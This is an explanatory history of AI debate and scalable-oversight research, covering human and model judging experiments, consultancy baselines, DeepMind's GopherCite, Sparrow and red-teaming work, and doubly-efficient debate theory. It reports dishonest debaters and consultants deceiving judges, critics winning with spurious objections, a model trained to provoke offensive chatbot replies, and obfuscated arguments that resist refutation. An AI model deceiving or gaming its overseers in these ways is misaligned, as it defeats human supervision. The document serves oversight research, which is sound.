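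The early results were discouraging. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to argue for a right or wrong answer to a question about a story, using up to 500 characters and a few quotations from it. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. They could search the story, and in some rounds they also saw the quotations, either alone or with the arguments.

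The quotations improved accuracy, but adding arguments to them did not improve it further. On questions whose wrong answer had passed both of the team's plausibility tests, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations added and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. About a quarter of the workers who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments.

The arguments in that experiment did not respond to each other, so the team added a round of counter-arguments. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes for each judgment. The judges were right 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.2% with arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that was not statistically significant. Giving judges stronger incentives to abstain when unsure did not reveal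 a benefit either.

Debate had little chance to help in either experiment, because the judges could look for the answer in the story themselves, and the writers could not argue with each other at length or answer the judges' questions. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) changed both conditions in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their judges saw only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted.

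The 19 participants included 12 undergraduates from NYU's debating team. Each debater's turn allowed 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations that the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop. If the judge ended with probability $p$ on the right answer after asking for $t$ extra rounds, the score was

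$$\log_2 p - 0.05\,t.$$

The first term is a proper scoring rule, like the one OpenAI had adopted, and the second discourages judges from continuing the debate for so long that they see most of the story.

### Consultancy as a baseline

Michael and colleagues also introduced *consultancy* as a baseline for debate. In consultancy, the judge questions a single expert, who has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer to defend. The consultant may write twice as much per turn as a debater, so the judge can see as much text per round as in a debate.

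They intended consultancy as a worst case of *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the common method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to earn high ratings. RLHF can reward answers that merely sound true, and consultancy makes that danger explicit by telling the expert to deceive half of the time.

With human experts, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, a difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, with an average of 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0. Consultancy was so inefficient that the average judge would have scored better by tossing a coin at the start. Dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest expert, which an opponent in a debate could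 have quoted.

Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, replaced the human experts. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% when it defended the right one. GPT-4 also kept repeating the same quotations.

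The human result is encouraging but fragile. The team added consultancy only in June 2023, four months after it began collecting debates, and the set of debaters changed over that time. In 46% of the debates that ended in a mistake, the honest debater failed to use important evidence, so stronger debaters might do better. But stronger debaters would presumably also lie better, and Michael and colleagues acknowledged that their dishonest debaters might have missed the best strategies. Bowman noted that after months of practice, judges still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of questions.

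### More persuasive models

Within a year, language models could argue well enough to replace the students. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison with models as the experts in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, which won a best paper award at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Debates lasted three rounds, each debater could use at most 150 words per round, and a tool marked the quotations that matched the story. The judges were either language models or people. The team trained 30 people as judges and kept 21 of them.

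| Experiment | Experts | Judges | No expert | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Much of the benefit for human judges came from having an expert at all. A single consultant raised their accuracy by 18 percentage points, and debate added another 10. For model judges, a consultant added 6 points and debate added another 22.

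Khan and colleagues also tested whether pressure to win pushes debaters towards the truth. They had each model write several arguments and used another model to pick the most persuasive, which requires no knowledge of the right answer. They then ranked 20 debaters in a tournament using Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Debaters earned higher ratings when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage grew as they became more persuasive, so judges became more accurate as debaters improved. Judges became less accurate as consultants grew more persuasive, because persuasion helped the dishonest consultants more.

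This result supports the central claim from 2018, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but only for questions about short stories, where a verified quotation can expose a false statement. Picking the best of 16 arguments also applies much weaker pressure than training a model to win.

The result of one of the comparisons was partly due to a gullible judge, which made consultancy look worse than it needed to. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk given a year after his own experiment, Michael (2024) said that the model judge had believed the consultant around 90% of the time.

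### Training models to debate

At Anthropic, Radhakrishnan had already tried training the debaters. Earlier attempts there had failed because the models did not engage with their opponents, so he had each debater write a single essay without seeing the other side's. He used reinforcement learning to train versions of Claude 2 to win, and in parallel he trained the judge using the correct answers. After 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on new questions had risen from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw only the question and the two answers stayed at about 67%.

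The debaters became better at winning, but Radhakrishnan found no strong relation between their skill and the judge's accuracy, a less favourable result than the trend in the tournament by Khan and colleagues. Radhakrishnan thought the models of the time were probably too weak to show the effect, and he considered more tasks the most urgent need.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen and colleagues (2024) repeated the test at NYU with a better-calibrated judge and a version of Meta's Llama that they trained to debate. Judge accuracy rose with the debaters' strength. The researchers compared debate with *double consultancy*, in which the judge reads arguments from two consultants who defend opposite answers and never respond to each other.

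A one-turn variant separates the effect of training from the effect of rebuttal. Neither model can answer the other in a single turn, so debate and double consultancy look identical to the judge. The two gave equal accuracy before training, but debate gave better results afterward, apparently because the models had learned more useful behavior from competing.

Michael drew a modest conclusion from the NYU work. The experiments showed that a supervisor could judge more accurately, but the aim was to use those judgments to train models to answer more accurately. He also pointed to DeepMind's less favourable results on questions with no hidden text. He thought debate would need as much investment as companies had put into RLHF, including a lot of human feedback, and that well-resourced organisations were best placed to try it.

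### Experiments in 2025 and 2026

Judges in the story experiments had no opinion before they started, because the plots were obscure science fiction, but real supervisors often have opinions already. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) therefore tested debate and consultancy on 121 claims about COVID-19, using judges with strong and differing beliefs.

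In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) took this further with 507 people and ten little-known scientific and technological developments. They chose questions so that about half the judges would start with the wrong general belief. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably also misjudge a more specific claim about US policy on them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite claims in three turns of up to 100 words each. The copies knew more than the judge but had no secret text to draw on.

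People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028), while with a consultant it barely changed, from 51.3% to 48.8%. This is weaker evidence for debate than it appears, because the debate group started about ten points lower and so had more room to improve, and 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that gain (from 50.6% to 58.4%) could easily have been due to chance.

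Groups judged debates more accurately than individuals did, and combining several people's answers by weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Voting also avoids a risk of discussion, which is that outnumbered judges may give up a right answer. On panels of similar judges, they did this more often than they corrected a wrong answer, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. On diverse panels, outnumbered judges corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up right ones.

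Model judges gained much less from debate. It raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not statistically significant. This is a problem for training with debate at scale, because people can't judge every debate and a model has to judge in their place. An earlier study from the same group, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), used only a model as the judge and listed that as a limitation.

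Elasky and colleagues looked for conditions in which a model judge does benefit from debate. They used programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, because a computer can check the answers. One model proposed a solution, and a critic could agree or disagree. In their version of consultancy, the proposer defended its own answer. This is a fairer baseline than consultancy with assigned answers, which can look weak only because the consultant has to defend an answer it would never have given.

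In three of five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge, debate improved the judge's ability to tell correct from incorrect solutions by 14 to 16 points on a 100-point scale, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong ones. One of these gains fell to about 7 points with a simpler prompt. The other two pairings showed no effect.

Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising a wrong answer and when the judge checked what the critic said. In the pairs where debate didn't help, the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection rather than check it, and checked the solution less than it had without a critic. Elasky and colleagues present this as a hypothesis because five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

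They also found that almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. At least on problems like these, then, once the models are trained, most of debate's benefit comes from the part that OpenAI kept in its critics. The experiment did not test whether rebuttals matter during training.

Two other groups did work closer to that question in 2026. According to Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Gould and colleagues found that a critic improved accuracy but that optimising the critic through self-play added little. Wells and colleagues trained models to debate solutions to maths problems in front of a weaker model judge. The solutions became more accurate, but the critics learned to win with spurious objections.

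Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind, who report better results from their own debate training, suspect that the maths problems were too easy. Wells and colleagues started from a model that could already solve most of them, and they limited how much it could reason before answering. Even so, sceptics of debate have feared since 2018 that critics would win by misleading the judge.

### Use at OpenAI and Anthropic

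None of the OpenAI and Anthropic research above reports using debate to train or check a deployed model. Bowman said in 2023 that he did not expect debate to become a product for ordinary users. He saw it as a last resort, in which a small group of highly trained judges would verify that a system is safe or check that other methods of getting truthful answers work.

OpenAI's critic models came closer to everyday use. In June 2024 the company said it was beginning to give them to the people who assess ChatGPT's answers for training. This uses one part of debate, but the critic has no opponent and nobody judges between two sides. There is no public report of either company using the full method, but that is only weak evidence that neither has, because companies don't publish everything about how they train their models.

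## What did debate become at DeepMind while Irving worked there?

Irving was at DeepMind by 2021 and led its Scalable Alignment Team until December 2023. In its 2022 language-model papers, the team trained models to quote evidence, to provoke bad behaviour in other models and to follow rules in conversation, but not to debate each other. The main progress on debate itself was theoretical. A month before Irving left, he and two DeepMind colleagues published a version of the theory in which honest debaters no longer need unlimited computing power.

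### The Scalable Alignment Team

In 2022 DeepMind had two teams working on alignment. The Alignment Team ran many small projects and judged ideas largely by argument. The Scalable Alignment Team ran fewer, larger projects and tried the most promising ideas on the strongest language models available. Its aim was to make very capable systems do what people want, even when people find it hard to know what they want.

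While hiring that spring, the team listed *AI safety via debate* and the paper on social scientists among examples of its own work, although Irving had written both at OpenAI. The other examples all dated from 2021 or 2022.

The team summed up its approach as making AI critique itself. It started from the ways training on human ratings can go wrong. Raters may miss errors, the model may reach a good answer through bad reasoning that nobody sees, and a model that behaves well in training may still fail elsewhere. The team planned to help raters, make models' explanations match their real reasoning, and search deliberately for failures.

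It thought none of these would work alone. Help for raters is of little use if a model decides what to do and invents its reasons afterwards. An honest record of a model's reasoning could run to terabytes, so people would need help to read it. Even with both in place, rare failures would go unnoticed unless someone looked for them.

The DeepMind team used debate as its example of how to help raters. The team expected its eventual method to differ from pure debate in many ways. It considered the core idea to be that agents should critique themselves, which is looser than the zero-sum contest of 2018. The team also recruited cognitive scientists to run experiments with people, as Irving and Askell had urged in 2019.

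An undated DeepMind job advertisement, *Research Scientist, Machine Learning, Scalable Alignment*, lists debate among the techniques the team used to fine-tune language models, along with learning from human preferences, citing evidence and red teaming. The other three match papers from 2022, but a job advertisement is weak evidence that the team had also trained models to debate.

### Answers with quotations

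In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained a model called GopherCite to back each answer with a quotation from a web page. The software forced every quotation to match its source word for word. Paid raters judged whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it, and the model learned from their ratings. Irving supervised the project with Nat McAleese, who later worked on OpenAI's critic models.

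Raters found 80% of GopherCite's answers to one set of factual questions plausible and supported, and 67% of its answers to a set that asked for explanations. These figures rose to 90% and 80% when the model declined to answer the one-third of questions it was least confident about.

An answer can be supported by a quotation and still be false. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers, raters accepted 59% of the model's answers as plausible and supported, but only 22% were truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan.

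Menick and colleagues intended quoting as a component that developers could build into other tasks, "such as open-ended dialogue or debate". They also suggested debate as a remedy for some of GopherCite's weaknesses. For example, a model can pick the one study that supports its claim and ignore several that failed to replicate it. An opponent rewarded for finding contrary evidence could quote the failed replications.

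Menick and colleagues thought an opponent could help with negative claims as well. No short quotation proves that no US president was ever an AI researcher, but a judge could accept the claim if the opponent fails to name one. Irving had worried about this kind of inference in 2019, when he asked what a failure to find a black swan proves. It is safe for presidents because the list is short and public, but they noted that claims about statistics would need "stronger protocols".

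### Models that attack other models

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues, again including Irving, used one language model to write questions that might provoke a chatbot, and a classifier to flag offensive replies. Of half a million questions written without any examples to copy, 3.7% drew an offensive reply. When the researchers rewarded the first model for drawing offensive replies, the rate rose above 40%. But 78% of its questions then contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible usually drew an offensive reply.

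The Scalable Alignment Team itself linked this work to debate. It said red teaming could be used alone or as part of a training scheme such as cross-examination.

### Sparrow

The team's largest project of this kind was Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) broke down good behaviour into 23 rules, such as not making threats and not claiming to have feelings. Raters tried to get Sparrow to break one rule at a time and reported whether they had succeeded. A model trained on these reports predicted rule violations, and Sparrow learned to avoid them and to give answers that people preferred. Raters could still get it to break a rule in 8% of attempts, and its evidence supported its factual answers 78% of the time.

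Glaese and colleagues were more explicit about debate. They wrote that they chose dialogue as the task "in part to build experience and infrastructure" for using it to supervise models. They gave an example from their own chat channel of how judging a model's behaviour often takes several rounds of discussion. When a user asked for help finding a boyfriend, Sparrow mentioned that it was "clearly not a male". One author objected that Sparrow had assumed the user was a woman. A second pointed out that it hadn't, and the first then said the reply was pretty good. Another author noticed that Sparrow had implied it might have a gender.

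Humans made all of these corrections, but Glaese and colleagues thought capable models could eventually make them. "The adversarial case of dialogue for supervision is debate," they wrote. They said supervision also needs cooperation, so that people and models can work out what a question means, and they left open how to combine debate and cooperation. They called the evidence on one-step debate mixed, citing OpenAI's critiques of summaries and NYU's early experiments.

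Training Sparrow reduced violations of most rules, but not of those against stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical or legal advice. The team had collected less data on these rules because it wanted to protect raters from distressing material. It also suspected that search results had made some bad answers look convincing, and that raters who had never worked on the rules were rewarding replies that broke them.

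Bias persisted even where individual replies were acceptable, and a rater who reads one conversation at a time can't see a tendency that only appears across thousands of them. Glaese and colleagues measured this bias on a scale where 0 means that a model favours neither stereotyped nor counter-stereotyped answers, and 1 means that it always picks the stereotype. Reinforcement learning raised the score from 0.06 to 0.10 on one test.

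### Human judgement as an oracle

The theorems about debate still didn't show that any real system would have enough computing power to debate honestly. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) examined what debate can achieve when honest debaters have only a feasible amount of computing power and human judgement is expensive.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues treated the task as a program $M$ that runs for $T$ steps. For a language model, $M$ could be a set of instructions in plain English. At some steps, the program needs a judgment that only a person can make, such as whether a clause in a contract is clear. They represented the person by an *oracle*, written $\mathcal{O}$, which takes a question and returns yes or no, and which nobody can look inside. The oracle can also stand for other outside information, such as a search result or a camera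 reading.

Both debaters and the judge may consult the oracle. In practice, a debater uses what it learned in training to predict what a person would say, while the judge asks an actual person. Training therefore requires only as many human judgements as the judge requests, however much work the debaters do.

The oracle is also why the authors needed two debaters. The known ways of checking a single prover, including one in which the judge reads only three randomly chosen bits of a proof, rely on the kind of algebra Irving had distrusted in 2019. Nobody can rewrite a person's opinion as algebra. The general theorems are false once the computation may consult an arbitrary oracle, but competition between two debaters still works.

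Researchers have since looked for ways to remove the opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies the same kind of oracle-assisted computation as doubly-efficient debate, which it describes as its closest predecessor, but with only one prover.

### What doubly efficient means

Suppose Alice argues that the answer is yes and Bob argues that it is no. A debate protocol works if it satisfies two conditions:

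$$\text{answer is yes:}\quad \Pr[\text{judge accepts}] \ge c \;\text{ for honest Alice and any Bob}$$

$$\text{answer is no:}\quad \Pr[\text{judge accepts}] \le s \;\text{ for any Alice and honest Bob}$$

Here $c$ is above one half and $s$ is below it. The dishonest side may have unlimited computing power, but the honest side is limited to a polynomial number of steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues presented this as a formal version of the hope that telling the truth should be easier than lying.

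The protocol is *doubly efficient* if neither the honest debater nor the judge has to do much work. Ideally, the number of human judgements stays constant as the task gets longer. The name comes from earlier work on delegating computation, in which a customer wants to check a cloud provider's result with much less computation than redoing it would take.

The simplest protocol assumes a person who always gives the same answer to the same question. It applies the halving trick from 2018 to snapshots of the program's memory until only one step is in dispute. The judge checks that step, consulting the person at most once. An honest debater only has to run the program, whereas the 2018 theorem could require an exponential number of steps. But the judge still has to read complete snapshots, which may be large.

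Cross-examination removes that burden. Alice writes out the entire run, Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge reads only that step and the earlier entries it depends on.

### One disputed step in a long computation

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use contracts as their motivating example. A misplaced comma in a contract can cost millions, but nobody wants to pay an expert to read every draft a model produces in training. Suppose a contract has 10,000 clauses, and the buyer will accept it if at most 20 are ambiguous. The program goes through the clauses in order, asks a person whether each is ambiguous, and counts the ambiguous ones.

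Suppose 25 clauses are ambiguous, but Alice claims there are only 20. She has to write down an answer and a running count for every clause. Her record starts at 0 and ends at 20, so it must contain a false answer or a mistake in the arithmetic. Bob works through the same clauses, predicts what a person would say about each, and compares his results with hers. At clause 7,312, Alice has written "clear", but Bob predicts that a person would call it ambiguous, so he names that clause. The judge shows it to a person, who agrees with Bob, and Alice loses.

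Bob has to name a step where Alice introduces an error into her record. If he picked clause 7,313, Alice would win, because the judge would find that she had added correctly to the count above it, even though that count was already wrong. If Alice's mistake were in her arithmetic, the judge could catch it without asking anyone. If her record were entirely correct, every step Bob could name would pass.

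The judge reads one clause whether the contract has 10,000 or a million. Random checks would probably miss the problem. If Alice had misreported five of 10,000 clauses, a judge who picked one at random would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding a false answer.

With the halving protocol, Alice and Bob would need about 14 rounds to reach the same clause. Either of them can feasibly find the true count by going through the clauses, unlike in the prime-counting example from 2018.

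### When people disagree

People don't always answer the same question the same way, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also let the oracle answer at random, with a fixed probability of yes for each question. Irving and colleagues had left this case open in 2018, because a dishonest debater could choose the noise to favour itself.

The 2023 protocol prevents this by making the debaters produce the noise together. Each step works as follows.

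1. Alice states the probability that the next answer is yes, for example 0.75.
2. Separate copies of Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1.
3. The protocol adds the numbers and discards any whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3.
4. If the result is no higher than Alice's probability, the answer for this step is yes. Here 0.3 is below 0.75, so it is yes.
5. Bob may stop the debate and dispute Alice's probability.

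If either number is truly random, so is the result, and the other side can't steer it. Alice can then cheat only by giving a false probability. If Bob disputes a probability, the judge puts the question to many people and compares the share who say yes with Alice's figure. Alice wins if the two are close enough. If Bob never objects, the judge accepts the answer the run produced.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The review must leave out any study with a clear flaw in its methods. Alice leaves one out and estimates a three-in-four chance that a person would see the flaw. Bob objects, so human raters judge whether that study has a clear flaw, and nobody has to check the rest of the review. Alice wins if about three-quarters of the raters see the flaw.

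Small errors can still add up. If Alice shifts every probability by an amount too small for the judge to notice, the final answer may change after thousands of steps. The authors therefore measure how sensitive a program is to such shifts. A program is *$K$-Lipschitz* if replacing the oracle $\mathcal{O}$ with any other oracle $\mathcal{O}'$ changes the chance of a yes by less than $K$ times the largest change in any single answer:

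$$\left|\Pr[M^{\mathcal{O}}=1]-\Pr[M^{\mathcal{O}'}=1]\right| \;<\; K\cdot\max_z\left|\Pr[\mathcal{O}(z)=1]-\Pr[\mathcal{O}'(z)=1]\right|$$

### The theorem and its cost

The main theorem covers any question that a $K$-Lipschitz program can answer correctly at least two-thirds of the time. For such a question, there is a debate in which honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5 if the answer is yes, and dishonest Alice wins with probability at most 2/5 if the answer is no. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result makes the verdict more reliable.

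The table lists the resources needed for a program that takes $T$ steps, uses an amount $S$ of memory, and asks questions of length $l$. The symbol $O$ describes how fast each requirement grows, ignoring constant factors.

| Protocol | Work for an honest debater | Judge's time | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving, consistent person | $O(T\log T)$ | $O(S\log T)$ | $O(1)$ |
| Naming one step, consistent person | $O(T\log T)$ | $O(l\log T)$ | $O(1)$ |
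| Joint randomness, noisy person | $O(K^2T\log T)$ | $O(K^2+l\log T)$ | $O(K^2)$ |

An honest debater does little more work than solving the problem directly would take. The number of human judgements depends on how sensitive the program is, but not on how long it runs.

When Brown-Cohen and colleagues presented the work at the 2024 ICML conference, their slides informally stated that any problem a probabilistic program can solve needs only a constant number of human judgements. That omits the condition on $K$, which greatly affects how many judgements are needed. Suppose a program asks 10,000 questions and returns the majority answer. If the answers are almost evenly split, shifting every probability by half a percentage point can easily change the outcome. $K$ is then about 80 and $K^2$ about 6,400, so debate does little to reduce the judge's work. If nine in ten answers are yes, $K$ is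 only about 2.5.

The number of human judgements is constant, but it can be large. When $K$ is 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million human judgements to settle one disputed step, because the judge has to detect an error of about a sixth of a percentage point. The authors picked constants that made the proof work. A practical version could presumably accept larger errors, but they didn't test one. They checked the theorem with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, though they wrote that they did so mainly to learn Lean.

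The theorem shows that a winning honest strategy exists and takes a feasible amount of computation, but not that training will find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed training the debaters by self-play, as in the 2018 paper, but they kept the opponent after training. When a user asks a question, Bob checks Alice's work without needing a human judge, and the user trusts the answer only if Bob finds no fault.

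### Arguments that nobody can check

In the contract example, the debaters know in advance which program to run. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also covered cases where Alice has to find the solution herself. She presents a plan and a step-by-step argument that it works, and the program checks each step. For instance, she could design the caffeine review as well as carry it out.

With a noisy judge, this extension reaches the class MA with an oracle added, the same limit Barnes and Christiano found in 2020. But the new theorem greatly reduces the judging needed within that limit. If a person could verify an argument by reading all of it, the judge can verify it with a number of human judgements that doesn't depend on the argument's length.

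The theorem assumes that such an argument exists at a feasible length, that the honest debater can write it, and that a patient person can check every step. This assumption leaves the problem of obfuscated arguments unsolved. In the contract example, Bob finds the false entry by rereading the clauses, but in the 2020 factoring example, no known feasible program would identify which of the liar's claims is false.

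A judge could reject any answer without a checkable argument. That would stop a liar, but it would also exclude true answers that a system has learned from experience and can't prove. The older theory was meant to cover more answers by allowing debaters unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a liar can then quickly produce an argument that takes exponentially long to refute. They asked whether some intermediate model could avoid both problems, and left the question open.

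The theorem also depends on the quality of human judgement. It allows for people who disagree, but not for people who are consistently wrong. If three-quarters of raters see a flaw that isn't there, the protocol treats 0.75 as the correct probability and rewards Alice for stating it. The paper raises the question of whether debate could tolerate an oracle that errs on some questions. It also acknowledges that it may assume too much of the debaters, who have to predict human judgements very accurately on every question.

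The 2023 theory therefore met only part of the 2018 paper's request for results that don't assume unlimited debaters and faultless judges.

### Two new researchers

Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras, Irving's co-authors, both worked at DeepMind. Their paper cites no earlier work by either of them, so they were probably new to the subject. When Irving left in December 2023, DeepMind had at least two other researchers who had helped develop the theory. Both later worked with him on the 2025 paper on prover-estimator debate.

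## Did debate research continue at DeepMind after Irving left?

DeepMind kept working on debate after Irving left in December 2023. It published its first large set of debate experiments seven months later, without him. By 2026 its researchers had trained a model to debate, which none of the papers he worked on there had done. In this published work, they don't report using debate to train a model that DeepMind has released.

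DeepMind had committed itself to this line of research before Irving left. On 20 August 2024, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan of DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team published *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a summary of the team's work. It lists *amplified oversight*, their name for scalable oversight, among three "big bets" of the previous year and a half. The bet therefore dates from early 2023, when Irving still led the Scalable Alignment Team. DeepMind's research after he left can show whether it kept that commitment, but not whether it would have made it without him.

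### Nine tasks instead of short stories

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether debate helps a weaker model judge a stronger one. Earlier experiments had mostly given debaters an advantage by hiding a story from the judge. Future AI systems will probably also know more and reason better than their supervisors, so the DeepMind team wanted tasks that covered those gaps too. It took 128 two-choice questions from each of nine datasets and made about 5 million calls to language models.

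Three of the nine question sets came with an article that only the debaters could read and quote. In five others, the judge had the same information as the debaters. Those five covered school maths, logic puzzles, common misconceptions, general academic knowledge and very difficult science questions. The ninth had college-level questions about images that both the judge and the debaters could see.

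Gemini Pro 1.5, a large Google model, played both debaters. The debates lasted three rounds, with at most 150 words per turn, and each debater submitted the most persuasive of four drafts. The four judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a small open model, to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, though Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that consultancy is probably easy to beat. A harder test is whether a judge does better after a debate than when it answers alone without seeing any article.

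| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, article hidden | Debate compared with answering alone, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

When the article was hidden from the judges, three of the four gained from debate, but every judge did best when it could read the article. When nothing was hidden, only GPT-3.5 gained (p = 0.037). Debate made no significant difference on the image questions (p = 0.11), so GPT-3.5's result was the only gain in five comparisons and is weak evidence. Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse after a debate between copies of itself, though in that case the judge was no weaker than the debaters. Kenton and colleagues considered GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges and concluded that debate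 gave them little or no benefit over answering alone.

One round of debate worked as well as three, and choosing the best of four drafts did not significantly help. Both results count slightly against debate, because in theory later rounds should expose flaws in earlier ones, and choosing among drafts was a simple substitute for training. Asking judges to reason step by step before answering tended to lower their accuracy, perhaps because weak judges then ignored the debaters' better reasoning.

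The team also ranked five debaters by skill, as Khan and colleagues had done with stories. All five were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, but this advantage did not clearly grow with skill. Stronger debaters made the judge only slightly more accurate, so the encouraging trend from the story experiments was much weaker on other tasks.

### When the AI chooses its side

Assigning sides is convenient for an experiment, but a developer would normally ask a model for its own answer. Kenton and colleagues approximated this by sorting their existing transcripts. For *open consultancy*, they kept the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. For *open debate*, they treated the debater assigned the model's own answer as having chosen it, while the opponent defended the alternative.

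On questions with nothing hidden, the model's own answer was right 84% of the time. A judge who always agreed with it would get the same score and never catch a mistake. Judges in open consultancy behaved somewhat like this, and were about as convinced when the consultant was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, judges accepted right answers a little less often but rejected wrong ones much more often.

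Debate did not raise overall accuracy here, and it lowered accuracy when the articles were hidden. It still looks better as a source of training rewards, because a judge who accepts a model's mistakes will reinforce them. This was the most favourable result for debate in the 2024 experiments, although the models in those transcripts had not chosen their sides.

### Why the judge got it wrong

Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates in which their strongest judge had picked the wrong answer. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge made a logical error of its own, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw. The other 12 were about common misconceptions. In six of those, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater picked the reading that suited it, much as OpenAI's dishonest debaters had done with "the iceberg".

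In their summary that August, Shah and colleagues concluded that the arguments were quite good and that the models were bad at judging them. They planned to train judges to imitate human judges better, and then to train the debaters. Training might also change the debaters' behaviour. The models had already learned from human ratings to be honest, among other things, so they may have been unusually bad at lying.

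The experiments mostly took place after Irving left, since Gemini Pro 1.5 dates from 2024 and the team adapted its prompts from Khan and colleagues' paper of the same year. The planning may have started earlier. Zachary Kenton and Noah Siegel shared first authorship, and Brown-Cohen, who had written the 2023 theory paper with Irving, was a co-author. Irving was not an author and is not named in the acknowledgements, which list Khan, Michael and Arnesen, among others. Their inclusion fits the design, which is closer to the story experiments than to anything Irving's team had published at DeepMind.

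### Debate in DeepMind's plans

DeepMind kept debate in its plans despite these results. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how the company intends to prevent severe harm from AI systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults at most non-physical tasks. The plan has 30 authors, including Kenton and Brown-Cohen but not Irving.

Amplified oversight comes first in the part of the plan on *misalignment*, where an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. It aims to judge each output as well as a person who understood all of the system's reasons for it and had unlimited time to reflect. Debate is the plan's "prototypical example" of this approach.

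But debate addresses only one source of misalignment, a flawed reward. A model trained on accurate rewards may still behave badly in situations unlike its training. The plan therefore adds a search for inputs that make the model fail, as well as monitoring and access controls in case training doesn't work. Amplified oversight could also help with monitoring by checking outputs that a less resource-intensive system has flagged.

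In the 2025 plan, Shah and colleagues also explained why debate is hard to test. Hiding a text from the judge leaves the judge's reasoning intact, so it reproduces only part of the gap between people and superhuman AI. A weak model used as a judge may follow arguments so poorly that its verdicts are mostly noise. Choosing a task is also difficult, because ordinary human ratings are enough for easy tasks and current models may be unable to learn anything from very hard ones. Another open problem listed in the plan is that some good judgements have no short explanation, the difficulty with intuitions that Irving had described in 2019.

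In the wider team's next summary, *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote that the team now focused more on "landing things in production". It had previously avoided working on the alignment of current Gemini models, but now expected that work to carry over to future systems. Shah and Farquhar highlighted preserving readable reasoning in models, DeepMind's framework for severe risks, and technical planning.

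Debate was not a highlight, but most of the amplified-oversight team's effort was going into experiments on it. Interpretability was another of DeepMind's 2024 bets. Its interpretability researchers had concentrated on sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding concepts inside a neural network, but moved most of their effort elsewhere after mainly negative results in practical tests. DeepMind was therefore willing to move away from a method that disappointed it, so it probably did not continue working on debate just out of habit.

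### Training a model to debate

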